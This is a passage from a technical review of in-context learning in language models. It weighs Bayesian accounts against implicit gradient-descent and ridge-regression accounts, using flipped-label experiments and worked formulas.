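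Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They are also weak evidence of inference. A program that repeated a randomly chosen earlier answer would satisfy the property exactly, because copying leaves the proportions unchanged on average. Language models readily copy from their prompts, even when the labels are nonsense, so copying is a plausible alternative explanation for the stable averages.

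Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) make the strongest claim, but for the narrowest setting. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, they analyse a simplified transformer trained on several types of regression task, in which the label is a number. They prove that with enough training its predictions approach those of an ideal Bayesian, and that uncertainty about the type of task falls exponentially as examples accumulate. Their transformer gives every example equal attention regardless of order, so it can't show the recency effects that Kossen and colleagues found or the selective lookup that Gao and Gao traced. The proof also assumes that test tasks come from the same mixture as the training tasks, so it doesn't cover prompts that contradict that mixture.

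### Can a prior chosen afterwards be wrong?

When a model departs from Bayesian predictions, a defender of the Bayesian view can always propose a different prior. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models broadly updated as Bayesians on biased coins, and attributed the deviations mainly to poorly calibrated priors. *BayesBench* (2026) reports less support for the Bayesian view from a similar test with 100 tosses. Smaller models often stayed too close to even odds, while larger ones frequently made predictions much closer to 0 or 1 than a Bayesian with a uniform prior would.

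Even that overconfidence fits some prior. Suppose a learner considers only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 1% of the time and one that lands heads 99% of the time. If it sees 52 heads and 48 tails, the four extra heads make the second kind about 96 million times as likely, and the learner predicts heads with near certainty. It has applied Bayes' rule correctly to an absurd prior. The claim that the model is Bayesian therefore rules out very little unless the prior is independently limited.

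The model's zero-shot predictions don't reveal its prior. In the three-task example, the learner gives the flipped label a probability of 0.05 before any demonstrations, although its prior on the flipped task is only one in a million. Almost all of that 0.05 comes from noise in the default task. Two learners with nearly identical zero-shot predictions could therefore need very different numbers of flipped demonstrations before reversing their answers, or one of them might never do so.

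Researchers can avoid the problem by setting the prior themselves. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on prompts that began with 20 example datasets, all generated from the same prior, and ended with the dataset to predict. Changing the first 20 datasets changed the prior without changing any weights. On regression tasks, the network's predictions closely matched those of a Bayesian program that knew the general form of the prior and had to infer its details from the same datasets. A transformer can thus learn to approximate Bayesian inference, at least when it is trained only to do that. The experiment does not show whether pretraining on ordinary text has the same effect.

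For pretrained models, the best tests have outcomes that don't depend on the exact prior. Falck and colleagues' martingale test is one, and its results count against a model that treats demonstrations as exchangeable. Another would compare default and flipped labels at many prompt lengths. If the demonstrations supply equally strong evidence in both cases, the formula with *b* and γ implies that the gap between the two log-odds stays constant as demonstrations accumulate, whatever the size of the prior. A gap that steadily widened or shrank would contradict the formula. Researchers could also fit the formula to prompts with up to 32 demonstrations and check whether it predicts the results with 128.

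Flipped-label experiments have mostly tested weaker predictions of the Bayesian view, such as that more contrary evidence moves the answers further and that stronger priors take more evidence to overcome. The results broadly match these predictions, but any learner that starts with a bias and responds to data would behave in much the same way.

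## Do the results fit the view that the model runs a learning algorithm on its demonstrations?

A Bayesian account describes a model's predictions but not how the network computes them. Some researchers propose that the network fits a small model to the demonstrations, much as a statistician fits a line to data, and uses it to label the query. This would happen within a forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces a prediction, and would change only the network's temporary representations. On this view, the network treats flipped labels like any other data and should learn the flipped mapping if it sees enough of them.

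### Fitting a line in a forward pass

The main evidence comes from small transformers trained from scratch on regression problems. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) uses a set-up that many later papers share. Each input *x* is a random list of 20 numbers, and its label is a weighted sum of them, *w*·*x*. The weights *w* change with every prompt, so the network has to infer them from the demonstrations.

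Statisticians have several standard ways to estimate *w*. Ridge regression picks the *w* that minimises

Σ (*y*ᵢ − *w*·*x*ᵢ)² + λ|*w*|²

The first term penalises errors on the demonstrations and the second penalises large weights. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, instead starts from a guess and repeatedly moves *w* a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

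Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer of modest size can carry out a step of gradient descent, or update a ridge solution to include one more example. They then trained transformers on problems with eight weights and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. A 16-layer network agreed closely with least squares, and much less well with nearest-neighbour methods or a single gradient step. When the labels contained random noise, the best match was ridge regression with

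λ = noise variance / prior variance of the weights

which is the value that makes ridge regression the optimal Bayesian predictor for these problems. The match also depended on depth. Networks with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression and those with eight or more like least squares, while a one-layer network was closest to a single gradient step, though not very close.

Akyürek and colleagues also found traces of the calculation inside a trained network. A small classifier-like probe could recover the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, around layer 7 and the estimated weights around layer 12. Both algorithms would compute these quantities in that order.

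von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a simpler construction. They used linear attention, which leaves out the step that makes attention weights add up to one. For a learner that starts from zero, one gradient step with step size η on *n* demonstrations predicts

(η/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ·*x*)

Each demonstration contributes its label multiplied by the similarity between its input and the query. An attention head can compute this by using the inputs as keys and the labels as values.

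Suppose we score favourable reviews and the label Positive as +1, and hostile reviews and the label Negative as −1. Each demonstration's contribution to the prediction for "Amazing." is its label score times its review score. With flipped labels, "Subpar acting." contributes (+1)(−1) and "Beautiful film." contributes (−1)(+1). With η = 1, the average is −1, or Negative. This arithmetic resembles the lookup that Gao and Gao traced, in which heads copy labels from demonstrations of the query's class.

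When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on such problems, it learned the weights they had constructed, apart from a rescaling. It also made the same errors as gradient descent on inputs larger than any it had seen in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The exact algorithm is still in dispute, even for these networks. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

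### Do language models do the same?

These experiments show that a transformer can learn to run a regression algorithm when it trains only on regression prompts. But language models train on ordinary text, which rarely looks like a list of labelled examples. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only part of in-context learning. In 2025, Dherin and colleagues still called implicit gradient descent a "prominent hypothesis".

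Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) give several reasons for doubt in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* At the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would require key and query matrices with more than 99.99% zeros, and the real matrices are far denser. This argument is weaker than it looks, because changing the coordinates in which a network stores its representations would fill in the zeros without changing its predictions. A better objection is that the construction divides by the number of demonstrations without specifying how the network would obtain that number.

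The effect of demonstration order is a more serious problem for this view. Gradient descent on the average error and ridge regression both give the same result whatever the order of the examples. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news demonstrations in ten different orders, and its output varied more than when they trained it on the same examples with methods that do depend on order. Kossen and colleagues' finding that later demonstrations have more influence also suggests that order matters.

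Shen and colleagues also compared prompting a model with one to eight demonstrations to training it on the same demonstrations. The two methods gave quite different next-token probabilities, and prompting was usually more accurate. On short film reviews, the trained model reached only 49% accuracy with eight examples and 75% with 512. These results rule out a close match with ordinary training of the whole network, but not gradient descent on some small model hidden in the representations. The researchers tried training parts of single layers as stand-ins for such a model, but there are far too many candidates to test.

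Dai and colleagues made an influential argument for the gradient-descent view by comparing how demonstrations and training change a language model's internal activity. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on models with 1.3 billion weights and added a control, a network with random weights that can't do in-context learning. On short film reviews, the similarity between the two changes in attention outputs was 0.05 for the trained model and 0.09 for the untrained one, where 1 means that the changes point the same way. A second measure, based on changes in attention patterns, showed greater similarity in the trained model on three of five datasets. But an untrained network often shows as much similarity to gradient descent as a trained one, so this similarity is poor evidence for the gradient-descent view.

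Deutch and colleagues also point out that in ordinary training, the change to each layer depends on errors passed back from later layers, whereas in a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A version of gradient descent with the same restriction raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

### Flipped labels as regression data

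Although language models probably don't run textbook regression, the idea gives a precise prediction about flipped labels. The trained networks above had no old mapping to overcome, because their training problems had weights centred on zero. To represent a semantic prior, let ridge regression penalise the distance from a starting weight *w*₀:

Σ (*y*ᵢ − *wx*ᵢ)² + λ(*w* − *w*₀)²

For simplicity there is one weight, and every input is +1 or −1. If the labels are flipped, each one is −*w*₀*x*ᵢ, and the sum of squared errors becomes *n*(*w* + *w*₀)². Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

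*n*(*w* + *w*₀) + λ(*w* − *w*₀) = 0

*w* = −*w*₀ (*n* − λ) / (*n* + λ)

So the prior has the same weight as λ demonstrations. With λ = 10, this is the path that the centre of a cluster took in the example of Lin and Lee's theory, and the table extends it.

| Flipped demonstrations | Weight, as a multiple of *w*₀ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.00 |
| 30 | −0.50 |
| 90 | −0.80 |
| 190 | −0.90 |

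The weight crosses zero at *n* = λ, reaches half its full flipped strength at *n* = 3λ, and reaches full strength only in the limit. A model that has overridden its prior but is still less confident than with default labels may therefore be learning correctly. With default labels the weight stays at *w*₀ throughout, so with flipped labels it falls short by 2λ/(*n* + λ) of the default strength. If λ = 10, the learner gains less than two percentage points between 90 and 100 demonstrations, which would look flat on a graph. But between 90 and 180 demonstrations the shortfall nearly halves, from 20% to 10.5%. If doubling the number of demonstrations left the weight unchanged, that would rule out this learner.

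It wouldn't refute every learning algorithm, however. Gradient descent on the average error behaves differently if the network has only enough layers for *K* steps. Starting from *w*₀, it ends at

*w* = −*w*₀ [1 − 2(1 − η)^*K*]

This formula doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. With η = 0.3, five steps take the weight to −0.66*w*₀ whether the prompt contains ten flipped labels or ten thousand. This learner plateaus permanently because its number of layers limits how many steps it can take, even though nothing about the prior is special.

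### Comparison with the measurements

Gao and Gao's measurements allow a rough estimate of λ. In the ridge formula, the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations (R) is proportional to *n*/(*n* + λ), and the part that follows word meaning (P) is proportional to λ/(*n* + λ), so P/R is λ/*n*. With twelve demonstrations, the measured ratios imply that the prior has as much weight as about 12 demonstrations in the 0.6B Qwen3 model, 11 in the 1.7B and 4B models, and 9 in the 8B model.

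If the formula held, Qwen3-4B would reach half its default margin after about 32 flipped demonstrations and Qwen3-8B after about 26. Gao and Gao's flipped prompts all had twelve demonstrations, so there is only one data point per model, which is enough to fit λ but not to test the shape of the curve. The formula is also too simple because it keeps the margin with default labels constant, whereas real models become more confident as default demonstrations accumulate.

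For a finite prompt, the ridge formula also predicts the flattening that Kossen and colleagues took to be permanent. Doubling the prompt length would show which explanation is right, because under the formula the shortfall should roughly halve.

Even a real plateau may have a cause other than the prior. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, trained transformers to fit wavy curves of unknown complexity and compared them with the best possible Bayesian predictor. The transformers needed at most 10% more demonstrations than this predictor to reach a modest level of accuracy, but about 45% more to reach the highest levels. Adding demonstrations kept reducing their errors, but after the first few, their predictions stopped getting closer to the Bayesian predictor's.

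Nothing in those prompts contradicted an earlier mapping, so the transformers fell short because they were imperfect learners. Bigger networks and longer training prompts reduced the excess error but didn't remove the plateau. Joo and Klabjan conclude that the inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning, but their proof assumes that the excess error never falls below some fixed level. The proof shows how inefficient such a floor would make in-context learning, but doesn't explain why the floor exists.

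### Choosing a known task or learning a new one

Whether a trained transformer can reach a new mapping depends on how varied its training tasks were. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on regression tasks, each defined by eight weights and drawn from a fixed list. The list ranged from a few tasks to about a million, and the researchers tested each transformer on tasks outside it.

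With up to about 64 training tasks, a network behaved as if it had memorised the list. It predicted using a weighted average over those tasks, as in Xie and colleagues' formula, and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression, which can fit any set of weights. Training on more examples of each task made the network more like the memorising predictor until the number of tasks reached a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, more examples made it more like ridge regression.

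The result is surprising because memorising the list always gives a lower training error. It also bears on flipped labels, because a network that only chooses from its list can't reach −*w*₀ unless something close to −*w*₀ is on it, while a network past the threshold can reach it given enough demonstrations. The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Raventós and colleagues take this as a hint that language models may also learn tasks quite unlike their training text. But nobody knows how to count the tasks in such text, so we can't say which side of a threshold a language model is on.

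While Raventós and colleagues varied the training, Lin and Lee hold it fixed and vary the number of demonstrations. In their theory, retrieval dominates when prompts are short. A few demonstrations may lead the model to retrieve the wrong cluster of tasks, which raises the error until more demonstrations bring it down. They call this pattern early ascent.

Each cluster in this theory also has its own typical inputs. Film reviews with flipped labels are still film reviews, so the texts are evidence for the ordinary sentiment task, while the labels are evidence against it. If the texts keep that task's cluster probable, the model has to learn the new mapping by moving the cluster's centre, and λ then depends on how close together the tasks in the cluster are.

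Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain why training produces one kind of network or the other. They compare a memorising predictor, which knows only the training tasks, with a generalising one, which knows the wider distribution those tasks came from. The memorising predictor fits the training data better but is more complex, because it has to store every task. Leaving out some constants, the log-odds that a network memorises are

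γ*N*^(1−α) × Δ*L* − *C*

where *N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is the memorising predictor's advantage in fit, and *C* is the cost of its extra complexity. (The term in *N* has the same form as the evidence term in *Belief Dynamics*, with training in place of demonstrations.) Early in training *C* dominates and the network generalises. Later the advantage in fit can outweigh *C*, and the network loses its ability to handle new tasks. Adding tasks raises *C* and shrinks Δ*L*, so the switch comes much later. If α is 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio of *C* to Δ*L* quadruples the training needed.

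With three adjustable numbers, this formula predicted the outputs of transformers trained on regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns. On regression it accounted for 97% of the variation. Wurgaft and colleagues also corrected Raventós and colleagues on one point by showing that even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising. But Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula to sequences from the training tasks and left extending it to new ones for later, which is the main gap for the present question.

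Wider networks in these experiments memorised more, which could still be consistent with the finding that larger language models follow flipped labels more closely. A language model sees far more varied data than a few thousand regression tasks, and a larger one may have memorised "give the opposite answer" as one of its tasks.

### Do recognition and learning compete?

In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar trade-off in real language models by testing copies saved during pretraining. They used models with up to 12 billion weights and 16 classification datasets. Like Pan and colleagues, they measured task recognition with random labels and task learning with arbitrary ones. They counted it as competition when one rose and the other fell by more than a point between two saved copies.

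Every model showed some competition, and a few showed it more than half the time. Models with more intense competition tended to end up worse at in-context learning, with a correlation of −0.59. Among the Pythia models, which share the same training data, competition was generally weaker in larger ones, perhaps because they have room for both abilities.

The evidence for real competition is weak. Two scores that fluctuate independently will move in opposite directions about half the time. Better learning can also lower the random-label score, so the measure itself produces some of the apparent conflict. The correlation of −0.59 could be partly due to chance, since it comes from at most eleven models, two of which were clear exceptions.

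### What would separate the two accounts

For an ideal learner with a broad enough range of tasks, the Bayesian and learning-algorithm accounts make the same predictions. For example, ridge regression that starts from *w*₀ gives the same answer to every query as Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior centred on *w*₀. Raventós and colleagues called their more flexible networks non-Bayesian because they departed from a prior over the listed tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the same networks are Bayesian under a wider prior, so whether a network counts as Bayesian depends on the prior used.

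The accounts can still differ over whether the model selects a ready-made mapping or adjusts one piece by piece. Suppose a model represents sentiment in film reviews and in restaurant reviews separately, with a prior weight of 1 on each. If it sees many flipped film reviews and no restaurant reviews, ridge regression moves the film weight to −1 and leaves the restaurant weight at 1, because the demonstrations contain no evidence about restaurants. A model that selects "give the opposite sentiment" would reverse both. Testing restaurant reviews after film-only demonstrations would distinguish the two. Researchers would first have to check that the representations are separate, since ridge regression would also reverse both if they were shared.

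Comparing default and flipped labels at several prompt lengths would test the *Belief Dynamics* formula and would also help here, because half the gap between the two margins is P. In the ridge formula, P shrinks as demonstrations are added, so for Qwen3-4B it should fall from 2.5 nats at 12 demonstrations to about 1.6 at 24 and 1.0 at 48. If word meaning instead adds a fixed amount to the answer by a separate route, as Gao and Gao's results suggest, P should stay near 2.5 at every prompt length. A fall in P would also fit many Bayesian learners, but a constant P would count against any learner that gradually replaces its old weight with a new one.

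The view that the model runs a step-by-step algorithm makes a prediction about depth that a description of ideal inference does not. Von Oswald and colleagues found that applying their trained layer again, with a smaller step, reduced the error further on the same demonstrations. If a language model's flipped margin levels off because the model runs out of steps, passing the representations through some of its middle layers a second time should move the margin further towards the new mapping, without any new demonstrations in the prompt.
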